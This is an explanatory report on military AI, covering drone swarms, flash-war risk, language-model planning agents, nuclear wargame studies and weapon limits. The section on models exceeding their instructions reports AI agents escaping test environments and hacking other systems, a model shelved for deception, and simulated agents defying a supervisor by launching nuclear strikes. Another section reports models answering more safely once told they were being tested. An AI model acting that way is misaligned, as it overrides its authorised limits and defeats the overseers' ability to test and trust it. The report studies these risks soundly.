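Ukraine has the most combat experience with drone swarms. Its forces began using software from the company Swarmer in April 2024, first to lay mines and later for strikes. Missions usually involved three drones and sometimes eight, and the company had tested the software with 25. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reported in 2025 that one officer's unit had used the system more than a hundred times in a year. In a typical mission described by The Decoder, a technology news site, a scout drone maps the route to a Russian position and two armed drones follow. A person marks the area, and the drones coordinate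 to determine which one attacks and when.

It is less clear whether the drones also choose the target. Swarmer says that a person still authorises the final strike, according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, an AFP report from 2026, describes the software bringing several drones to an area, where human pilots take over and attack. It also quotes the head of the defence ministry's AI centre as saying that drone swarms were "in the testing phase". These accounts are compatible if the official meant larger and more independent groups than Swarmer's usual three drones.

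A demonstration on a farm in Maryland shows how drones can attack together without choosing their own targets. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), which summarises an article by the news agency Bloomberg, describes how an operator for the company Auterion selected five points on an image of an old British tank and pressed one button. Five quadcopters then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another with dummy bombs filled with chalk. By the definitions used for single drones, each of the five attacks was semi-autonomous.

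In January 2026, a single drone chose its own target on a snowy test range in Sweden. It found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene, InternetUA reports. The drone worked within an area that people had drawn on a map, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026).

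| Case | Vehicles | What they coordinated | Who or what chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer's missions in Ukraine | Usually 3, up to 8 | Flight, and which drone attacks when | A person marks the area; accounts differ on the final choice |
| Auterion's demonstration | 5 | Flight and a joint attack | A person |
| Swedish test | 1 | Nothing | Software, within a set area |

Combining the two abilities looks like a modest engineering step, and armies are working on it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a DARPA experiment in which four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats. The closest thing to joint target selection in combat is the May 2025 incident with seven Russian V2U drones, in which a human operator may have been involved. A Ukrainian specialist quoted in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a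 Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* still called the combat swarm "the holy grail".

### The argument about a "flash war"

Scharre worries more about what happens when both sides automate their weapons. Each army programs its systems to respond to the other's moves, but neither can test them against the other's software, which is secret. For example, a faulty sensor might make one side's drone swerve towards an enemy ship. The ship's defences shoot it down, nearby drones treat the shot as an attack and fire on the ship, and its escorts fire back. The two governments are now fighting before anyone has decided to, even though every machine may have followed its instructions. Scharre calls this a "flash war". He expects that large-scale combat at machine speed is perhaps several decades away, but thinks competition pushes armies towards it, because an army that waits for human decisions may lose to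 a faster one that makes worse decisions.

His model is the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs it from trading records. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly passed them on, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. All this trading counted as volume, so the program could keep selling fast into a market with few real buyers.

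The contract fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in it for five seconds. The price then steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. But the pause covered only that contract, and many individual shares kept falling. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. CNNMoney (2010) reported that regulators then approved a rule requiring every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% in five minutes.

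Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-speed traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. If war works similarly, automated weapons are more likely to turn an existing crisis into a battle than to start a battle when things are calm. The crash lasted long enough for people to act, but the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. People who supervise a fast system may have time to press a button but not to understand what is happening. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre's 2016 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The first failures and automatic responses took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find one wrongly closed valve and more than two hours to find another that was stuck open.

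### Where war differs from a market

The comparison with markets makes war look safer than it is in two respects. Markets recovered because an exchange could stop everyone at once. Every trade in the contract passed through its computers, and traders lost nothing to their rivals during the five-second pause because everyone had to wait. No one can pause two armies this way, and a side that pauses alone may lose its ships. Traders also had a reason to buy once prices had fallen far enough, whereas the first deaths in a battle tend to give people reasons to kill more.

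In other respects it exaggerates the danger. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, but drones have to fly to their targets and armies run out of them. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs an hour to cover 100 kilometres, which gives two governments time to telephone each other. A flash war is most plausible where attacks take little or no time to arrive, as between two fleets in a narrow strait or in attacks on computer networks. Governments can also choose to treat a clash as an accident. The United States and Iran did not go to general war after the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988.

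The Forge, an Australian military education site, describes two of the ways machines could cause escalation: one side could mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack, and leaders could take more risks when no crew is in danger. The second effect might be partly offset, since a government that has lost only a drone has less to avenge. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, notes that scholars have studied how drones affect escalation far less than whether drones make states readier to start conflicts. Nobody has yet documented a flash war, so the argument that one could happen rests on analogy and on how such systems might interact.

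A person with a few minutes to think can catch a machine's error, as the best-known near miss shows. In September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He checked with the ground radars, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction. Scharre adds that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not start a war, and they will more or less understand. A programmer has to turn that order into exact conditions or trust a trained system to interpret it.

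Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) describes a person in the loop as a human "circuit breaker", and an army can install one without its enemy's agreement. The disadvantage is smallest where the machines do not need to strike back by themselves. A ship's gun that destroys an incoming missile ends that attack and kills nobody, unless it has mistaken an aircraft for a missile, as the Patriots did. A system that also fires at the launcher starts an attack of its own. The 20 seconds justify automating the interception, but a counterattack can often wait a few minutes while a person finds out what happened, because the launcher will still be there.

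## Language models in military planning and weapons

Armed forces use language models mainly to read, write and plan. For example, an officer with a few minutes to find out why the other side fired may use one to go through the incoming reports. Armed forces rarely put a language model on a weapon, although at least one drone project has done so. Language models therefore tend to affect an attack earlier than classifiers do, while people are still deciding what to attack and how.

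### What armed forces use them for

The largest known deployment is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website where staff can use commercial language models for ordinary office work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon planned it for more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026. Claude is missing because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The military version of ChatGPT handles unclassified documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, and helps with tasks such as travel forms. GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week, according to a senior official cited in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

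Other uses are closer to the fighting. During the war with Iran, the US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, had programmers build AI tools inside its operations centre. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes one that read hundreds of pages of diplomatic cables and summarised those likely to affect the command's work, such as restrictions on bases or flights. Another took about 15 seconds to give the commander a summary of the previous day's movements and delays, which four or five people used to spend hours preparing. These figures come from the command's own head of data and AI, and don't show how often a summary left out something important.

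Armed forces are turning to agents for planning. An agent starts with a goal and a list of tools. The language model writes a request, for example for the fuel stocks at a base, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then processes the longer input and writes the next request, repeating this cycle until it produces a finished plan. Each step depends on the results of earlier ones, so nobody writes out the whole sequence beforehand.

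Thunderforge, a Pentagon project in which Scale AI is a contractor, uses agents for planning at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense article, reports that in an independent test, planning teams finished their analysis of a mission 36% faster and did work at least as good as the control groups'. The article also presents a Scale AI e-book for military leaders, so these may be the seller's most favorable results. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the US Army's cyber command has "mapped out" an entire network-protection team made up of agents, but the team is still at the planning stage.

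The Pentagon's Agent Network comes closest to weapons. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that the network would support everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", as Defense One (2026) reported. The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Pentagon unveiled the network on 25 June, according to the news site MeriTalk. It describes agents that constantly scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It also states that the network doesn't select or strike targets by itself, which would make it a decision-support system. This description is narrower than the one in January, and it is hard to tell whether the plan changed or only the wording. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reports continuing concern about how the Pentagon will govern its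 agents.

### How a language model differs from a classifier

Language models are harder to test than classifiers that sort vehicles. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, so testers can count how often it confuses a truck with a tank. A language model can write a supply plan or argue for a ceasefire, but it can also summarize a regulation that doesn't exist. Nobody can list all its possible mistakes in advance, and two experts may disagree about whether a plan is a mistake. Such disagreement makes it much harder to use the statistical rules that link the number of trials to a failure rate.

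A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, because it usually picks each next word or part of a word partly by chance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and Scale AI, put 9,514 questions about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each. On questions about whether to escalate a crisis, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Even a fairly consistent model could produce this result, since one that gives its most common answer about 84% of the time will give it five times in a row only about 43% of the time. But on 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others, which a commander who asked only once wouldn't see.

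Small changes in wording can matter even more. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had 20 models play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values." All 20 models became less willing. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models before the sentence was added. Civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models afterward, but mainly because the chance of success mattered less. The models as a group did not clearly give civilian deaths more weight.

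Chupilkin doesn't treat this as proof of deception, and one very direct sentence is an unusual way to begin a question. The result is still a problem for an army that wants to test a model before using it. A truck detector gives the same picture the same score during a test and in use, but a language model that recognises a test may give safer answers than it will give in use.

Companies can also change a commercial language model without telling its users. An army can insist on a fixed version and repeat its tests before accepting a new one, as it should with a classifier. Engineers can retest a classifier by rerunning the same labelled pictures and comparing the two scores, but for a language model they have to guess which of its many uses the update might have affected.

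Language models can explain their answers, which seems to give them an advantage over classifiers. But a model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the calculation behind the answer. Chupilkin cites 2023 research by Turpin and colleagues in which explanations left out cues that had influenced the answer. A reviewer can still check the facts in an explanation, such as whether a bridge can carry a tank, but can't assume that those facts produced the recommendation. An odd result may also be easier to notice in a drone's list of scores than in a language model's prose. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, warn that models present wrong answers in the same fluent, confident prose as right ones, which makes automation bias worse.

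### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can't watch language models advise leaders in a real nuclear crisis, so they study them in games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, all now long out of date, act for invented countries. The models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, though peaceful actions were more common.

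Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer language models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games, they led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and neither model could see the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one.

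In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against a copy of itself as two.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
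| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14, both through simulated accidents |

No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The most conciliatory action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which happened in about 7% of decisions.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the scenario. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, someone who had watched only the games without a deadline would have thought GPT-5.2 almost too cautious.

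Jensen and colleagues got much lower figures from their multiple-choice questions. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, although nuclear threats made up between 8% and 22%, depending on the model. The two studies' results are closer than they look, because the 2% is a share of answers and Payne's 95% is a share of games. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns with two decisions each, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). To reach 95%, the chance per decision would have to be about 9%. The decisions weren't independent, since each side reacted to the other, but the calculation shows how a choice that is rare in any one answer can become likely over a long crisis.

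The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a model that accounts for them should give different advice.

Language also affected decisions, which is harder to justify. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision at the end of a game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent couldn't retaliate. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs in either language. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision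 as a move in a board game. Their refusals therefore depended on how the question was framed.

### What a game can and cannot show

The rules of a game can produce some of the aggression that researchers measure, just as people attack more freely in board games than in life. In Payne's games, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme it was, and a side with enough territory won. Concessions saved no lives and brought no lasting peace, so there was little reason to make them. Some scenarios also included a statement that the model's opportunity might not come again.

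The rules don't fully explain the results, though, because two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns under the same rules without using a nuclear weapon. Differences between models in the same game are therefore better evidence than the overall rate of nuclear use. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their figures can't show whether models are more aggressive than human leaders. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, using a crisis between the United States and China, and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, though the models they tested are also now old.

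Abstract games may also remove the details that would make a player hesitate. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that the level of abstraction affects how much moral judgement a simulation involves. Touchent's instructions, for example, never mentioned civilians, while a real briefing would probably include estimates of how many people would die. Touchent also told the models that their leaders expected them to win.

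These weaknesses suggest that games exaggerate the danger, but Chupilkin's result suggests they could also understate it, since models that recognise a safety test may behave better than usual. Nobody can use a rate from a game to calculate the chance that a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real war. The games do show that a model can be restrained in one setting and aggressive in another, so passing one test does not show that a model is safe. Jensen and colleagues add that a working military system needs its own tests because it has its own instructions, documents and tools.

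### When models exceed their instructions

A model can also go beyond its assigned task. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg.

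This evidence comes from models and agents that were not weapons, so applying it to weapons is an inference. The evidence hardly applies to a drone's classifier, which has no tools to misuse. The inference is more plausible for military planning agents, because armies buy language models from some of the same companies and connect them to tools in much the same way.

A language model processes an instruction as more text, which makes some outputs more likely and others less likely but doesn't physically prevent anything the way a missing password or an unplugged cable would. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models in which simulated agents disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not remove the danger. The experiment has the same limits as other games, but it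 illustrates why a written order is a weak safeguard on its own.

Defenders of military agents can answer that OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before release, and that an army can restrict what an agent can reach. Both points are fair, but the escapes weaken the second, because a test environment is also supposed to restrict what an agent can reach. The consequences depend on what the agent can do. An agent that can only read files and write drafts will mostly cause harm through bad advice, while one that can change a target list or send orders to other software could cause harm before anybody reads its report.

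### The argument that models only advise

Military planners can reply that all this matters little as long as people make the decisions. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have committed in some form to keeping people in control of those decisions. On this view, a strange recommendation from a model is no worse than bad advice from a junior officer, which commanders are used to ignoring.

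But advice also determines which options a commander sees. Suppose an agent compares four responses to an attack: a blockade, a strike on an airfield, a strike on a radar station, and waiting a day for better information. It shows the commander only the three that promise the fastest results, leaving out waiting. The commander can reject all three but would have to think of waiting unprompted. An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because there is nothing on the page to check. If the Transportation Command's tool had left out a cable in which a country refused to let American aircraft cross its territory, the political adviser might not have noticed, since the tool was meant to save people from reading hundreds of pages.

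Pressure for speed makes such mistakes more likely to go unnoticed. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* gives the goal as "human decisions at machine speed". People can't think at machine speed, so either software has to take over the preparation or the commander has to spend less time considering the decision. A planning team that finishes its analysis 36% sooner improves control if it uses the saved time to question the result, but if it produces more plans instead, each plan may get less attention than before.

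An army that restricts a language model to giving advice can also change that restriction later. *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), a report from the US defence information centre CSIAC, describes agents as able to make decisions and act with minimal human intervention. Once an agent is connected to the army's planning software, letting it carry out part of the plan may only require granting it another permission.

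Human staffs also filter options, sometimes badly. According to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, AI agents could reduce groupthink and the habit of telling superiors what they want to hear, and could find approaches that planners would miss. This is a good reason to use a model alongside a staff that has already written down its own options, but a weaker reason to replace the staff, because headquarters that rely on the same model may all overlook the same thing. An army could also put each question to several models, or to one model several times, and show the commander where the answers differ. The extra computing would cost little, but someone would have to read several plans instead of one.

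## Limits built into weapons, and the case that AI makes force more precise

A timer or an empty fuel tank ends a drone's search whatever its software has calculated, so people can use limits like these to control a weapon whose individual choices they can't foresee. A written order is less reliable, because it only makes a language model less likely to do what it forbids.

Most of the possible limits appear in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group has since replaced the draft with a final report.

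### What each limit does and how it fails

| Limit | Test of control it mainly serves | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted target types | Predict, limit | The classifier confuses two types, or civilians use a permitted type |
| Area | Predict, limit | The weapon mistakes its own position, or civilians move in |
| Duration | Predict, limit | The situation changes before time runs out |
| Number of attacks | Limit | The first attack is already a mistake |
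| Required approval | Limit, stop | The link fails, or the reviewer can't judge the target |
| Abort command | Stop | There is no link, nobody is watching or there is too little time |
| Self-deactivation | Limit, stop | The mechanism breaks, or the harm comes first |
| Recorded logs | Establish afterwards | The explosion destroys them, or the army withholds them |

A list of permitted targets works best if it includes only objects that are military wherever the weapon finds them, such as tanks, warships and air-defence radars. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects of this kind. A civilian bus taking soldiers to the front may be a target during that trip, but it looks the same the next day, when it may be carrying children. Participants in a scenario exercise described by SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, agreed that weapons must comply with the laws of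 war but disagreed about which targets and surroundings to allow.

Even if a weapon is confined to a set area, people can still enter that area, so armies have to keep them out separately. This is why the landmine rules that states adopted in 1996 include fencing and monitoring.

A limit on the number of attacks stops a weapon from repeating a mistake indefinitely. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty banning bombs that scatter many smaller ones, exempts some weapons that carry fewer than ten small bombs, if each one seeks a single target and can destroy or deactivate itself. But limiting each weapon isn't enough if an army launches many, because a thousand drones that can each attack only once could still make the same mistake a thousand times.

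If a weapon needs a person's approval to attack, its designers have to decide what it does when no answer comes. If it holds fire, the army loses a target when the communications link is jammed. If it attacks after a short wait, the person has only a veto, and an enemy can remove it by jamming the link.

Aborting a strike also takes time. A drone diving at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second. Suppose the video reaches the operator 2 seconds late and the operator needs 3 seconds to understand it and react. By then the drone has flown another 140 metres, so the operator can't save anyone who comes into view closer than that. A fibre-optic cable would protect the link, but the operator would still need the 3 seconds.

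Experts disagree about how far an operator must be able to intervene. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* describes proposals ranging from an ability to cancel or suspend attacks to direct control "at all times". The draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism that disables it automatically. Under that wording, a drone without a radio could qualify if it had a timer that disabled it.

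Self-deactivation is much older than AI. A 1907 treaty required some naval mines to become harmless once the people who had laid them lost control of them. The mechanisms sometimes fail, and the 1996 landmine rules allow for this. Up to one in ten of the mines that an army scatters from a distance may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, but a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

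ICRAC (2018), a group of academics who campaign for controls on military robots, proposes tamper-proof records showing whether a person directly controlled each attack, because inspectors have practically no way to prove that a weapon's software lacks an autonomous option. Such records can't stop an attack, though people may take more care if they know that somebody will read them. A drone that explodes on its target also destroys its records, unless it has already transmitted a copy.

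Networked weapons make logging harder still, because the set of devices that finds, confirms and attacks a target can change with the circumstances, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out.

All these limits also depend on the software being unable to change them. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British advocacy group Article 36, recommends banning weapons that could alter the conditions under which they apply force.

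### The same software at sea and in a city

Suppose a navy sends an anti-ship weapon to search a square of open sea, 10 kilometres on each side, for 20 minutes, and an army sends a drone to search a city for "vehicles" for two hours. Each weapon can attack once. Both use the same recognition software, which detects 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

The navy can learn in advance nearly everything its weapon might meet. A merchant ship travelling at 20 knots (37 km/h) covers about 12 kilometres in 20 minutes. If the navy's radar shows only the enemy warship in the square and the 12 kilometres around it, no merchant ship at that speed can enter the square before the time runs out. A fast ferry at 40 knots could cover 25 kilometres, so a careful crew would check a wider belt.

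The army can't do the same. A car that averages 30 km/h covers 60 km in two hours, so almost any car in the city or its suburbs could enter the search area after launch. Many of those cars will be in garages when the army makes its last check.

The order to attack "vehicles" is too broad, because a delivery van is a vehicle and the software would be right to flag it. Suppose the army narrows the order to military vehicles, and the drone passes 5,000 civilian vehicles and 5 military ones. It would flag about 50 of the civilian vehicles and, on average, 4.75 of the military ones. If it attacks the first vehicle it flags, the chance that the vehicle is civilian is about 91% (50 out of 54.75). At sea, if the navy has overlooked one merchant ship, the chance that the weapon attacks it is at most 1%.

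Shortening the city search to 20 minutes would hardly help. The drone would pass about 830 civilian vehicles instead of 5,000, but it would also pass fewer military ones, so about 91% of the vehicles it flagged would still be civilian. It would also almost certainly flag something. A time limit is useful at sea because the search can end before civilians enter an empty area. A city is already full of civilians, so the army would have to search somewhere else, such as a road that civilians have left.

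Using the same error rates for both weapons understates the risk from the city drone. The ICRC notes that a weapon programmed to detect the signature of a military submarine is unlikely to react to a merchant ship, while one programmed to detect utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Buildings also block radio signals, so the city drone is more likely to lose its link when somebody needs to stop it. The navy's advantage comes mainly from the empty water, though, so it would lose much of that advantage in a busy strait.

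### The case for more precise force

Some supporters of military AI think it could reduce harm to civilians even in cities. A 2018 US paper for the CCW talks, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, describes software that finds civilians in hours of surveillance video, estimates damage before a strike and guides weapons more accurately. Larry Lewis, an American researcher who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, has proposed software that could prevent mistakes better aim would not, by warning a crew when civilians enter an area that looked empty earlier.

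Better guidance also allows smaller warheads, because a weapon that lands close to its target needs less explosive to destroy it. The American paper describes a missile, then in development, that was meant to deliver a 10-pound (4.5 kg) warhead within a metre of the target. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of explosive. Cutting the explosive to a tenth reduces that distance to about 46% of what it was and the area within it to about a fifth, though fragments can still travel further.

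Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because of how people behave under stress. In a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, which Arkin often cites, about a tenth reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that all civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Arkin has proposed a separate part of the software, an "ethical governor", that would block any attack that breaks rules programmed in advance. He doesn't think current robots meet the standard, and has supported a pause in deploying them until they do.

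Sauer's *Stopping Killer Robots* summarises the argument that machines could also wait longer before returning fire because they have no instinct to save themselves. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes how fatigue, distress and mental overload slow drone pilots' reactions and lead to errors, even though the pilots are far from the fighting. A guided weapon can also, in principle, turn away if a child runs into view, which an ordinary artillery shell cannot do.

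Supporters can also answer some doubts about today's software by pointing to progress. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) argues that a ban based on the current state of technology makes little sense. It raises the possibility that the sensors that help self-driving cars avoid pedestrians might also help weapons avoid civilians.

### Where the evidence falls short

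The American paper's best-known field example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam. Hundreds of American sorties over seven years failed to destroy it before a handful of laser-guided bombs succeeded. Using fewer bombs probably put fewer people nearby at risk. The example is good evidence that guidance makes bombing more precise, but very little evidence that software can choose targets, because people chose the bridge and it could not move.

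In most of the paper's other examples, people also choose the target. The CBU-105, however, is a bomb whose submunitions search for tanks and other armoured vehicles on their own. The paper compares it with scattering unguided submunitions, which is easy to improve on. Comparing it with a guided missile that a person had aimed at one tank would be more useful.

An army can therefore have many of the benefits without autonomous weapons. A smaller warhead, a better damage estimate and a warning about civilians all help a pilot who still chooses the target. The US government's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists a separate use, in which the weapon selects targets that the commander did not know of when activating it. Supporters need evidence about that use in particular, which guided bombs can't provide.

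The pilot of a remote-controlled drone is in no danger and can wait to see whether a figure is really armed, so removing fear from that decision doesn't require AI. Software has no feelings, so it won't act out of revenge, but it also won't refuse an order out of pity, as a soldier might. A commander who wants revenge can give it a wider area or a looser list of targets.

Removing the crew from danger doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In 2013, Lewis used classified data from about a year of the war in Afghanistan and found that American drone strikes were roughly ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. People piloted those drones, so the finding doesn't show that autonomous weapons would do badly, but it does show that precise weapons and calm surroundings aren't enough to protect civilians if the people using the weapons misjudge who is on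 the ground. In Minab, too, the missiles may have hit the targets people chose.

Calling off an attack requires recognising a reason to do so. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, and another who is about to lift a weapon and fire. Their movements may look similar to a sensor, but attacking the first soldier would be unlawful. The same problem applies to Arkin's governor, because a rule against attacking people who surrender works only if the software can recognise surrender.

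Even if each strike harms fewer civilians, an army may carry out so many more strikes that total harm rises. If the number of strikes triples and harm per strike falls by half, total harm rises by 50%. Harm per strike would have to fall by more than two-thirds for total harm to fall. Cheaper strikes don't always increase total harm, since some would replace an artillery barrage that would have done more damage. But in Ukraine, interviewees said guidance makes a drone three to four times as likely to hit its target. If so, an army that launches the same number of drones will hit three to four times as many targets, and whether civilians are safer depends on what those targets are.

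A fair test of the precision argument would give people and software the same scenes, information and time, in bad conditions as well as good ones. It would count wrongly attacked civilians and missed targets separately, because a system that never fires would harm no civilians but miss every target. It should also include people assisted by software, since an army can use both together.

Such a test would be practical. If people wrongly attacked in 2% of scenes and software in 1%, and their errors were unrelated, testers would need about 2,300 scenes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01², where 7.84 comes from the 80% chance and the 5% significance level.

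Part of such a comparison is already public. The Pentagon's figures for Maven show that people name objects in pictures more accurately than the software does. They don't measure decisions about whether to attack, and the published figure for bad weather covers only the software. The American paper gives no error rates for people or machines making whole attack decisions, and the ICRC's legal objections don't depend on such rates. An army that already has them could publish them without revealing how its weapons recognise targets, but it would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the software.

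## One capability, helpful and harmful uses

A detector that works poorly in fog will have the same weakness whether it guides a weapon or a rescue team. Mine-clearance organisations run detectors on drone photographs of fields, and rescuers run them on pictures of forests and mountains. Many of these detectors belong to YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a freely available family, and some are small enough to run on a drone's computer.

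People can often adapt a detector to a new use while keeping the method that turns a picture into boxes, labels and scores. The setting changes, and people change the examples the detector learns from, its goal, what they connect it to and who may act on its output.

| | Mine survey | Search for a missing person | Autonomous attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Mines, rockets, small bombs | People | Military vehicles, sometimes people |
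| Goal | Map every mine in view | Find everyone in view | Hit a target and nothing else |
| Output goes to | A map | A screen | The steering and the warhead |
| Who acts on it | A reviewer, then deminers | A search team | The weapon |
| Setting | Mostly land that the fighting has left | Often bad weather or darkness | An enemy who hides |
| A false alarm | Wastes a deminer's time | Wastes a search team's time | Can kill a civilian |
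| A miss | Can kill a farmer | Can leave someone to die | Usually lets a target escape |

Rescue and attack need very different thresholds because the consequences of mistakes differ so much. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm, *M* the harm from a miss, and *p* the probability that an object is what the user is looking for. Ignoring the object does *pM* of harm on average, and flagging it does (1 − *p*)*F*, so flagging is better whenever *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). If rescuers consider a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, they should check anything with a probability above about 0.1%. If an army considers a wrongful attack 1,000 times as bad as a missed target, its weapon should attack only above 99.9%. The army's threshold is much harder to apply because it requires scores that are accurate at the very top of the scale, and the overconfident US Air Force program from 2021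 would have failed badly at this.

### Finding mines in Ukraine

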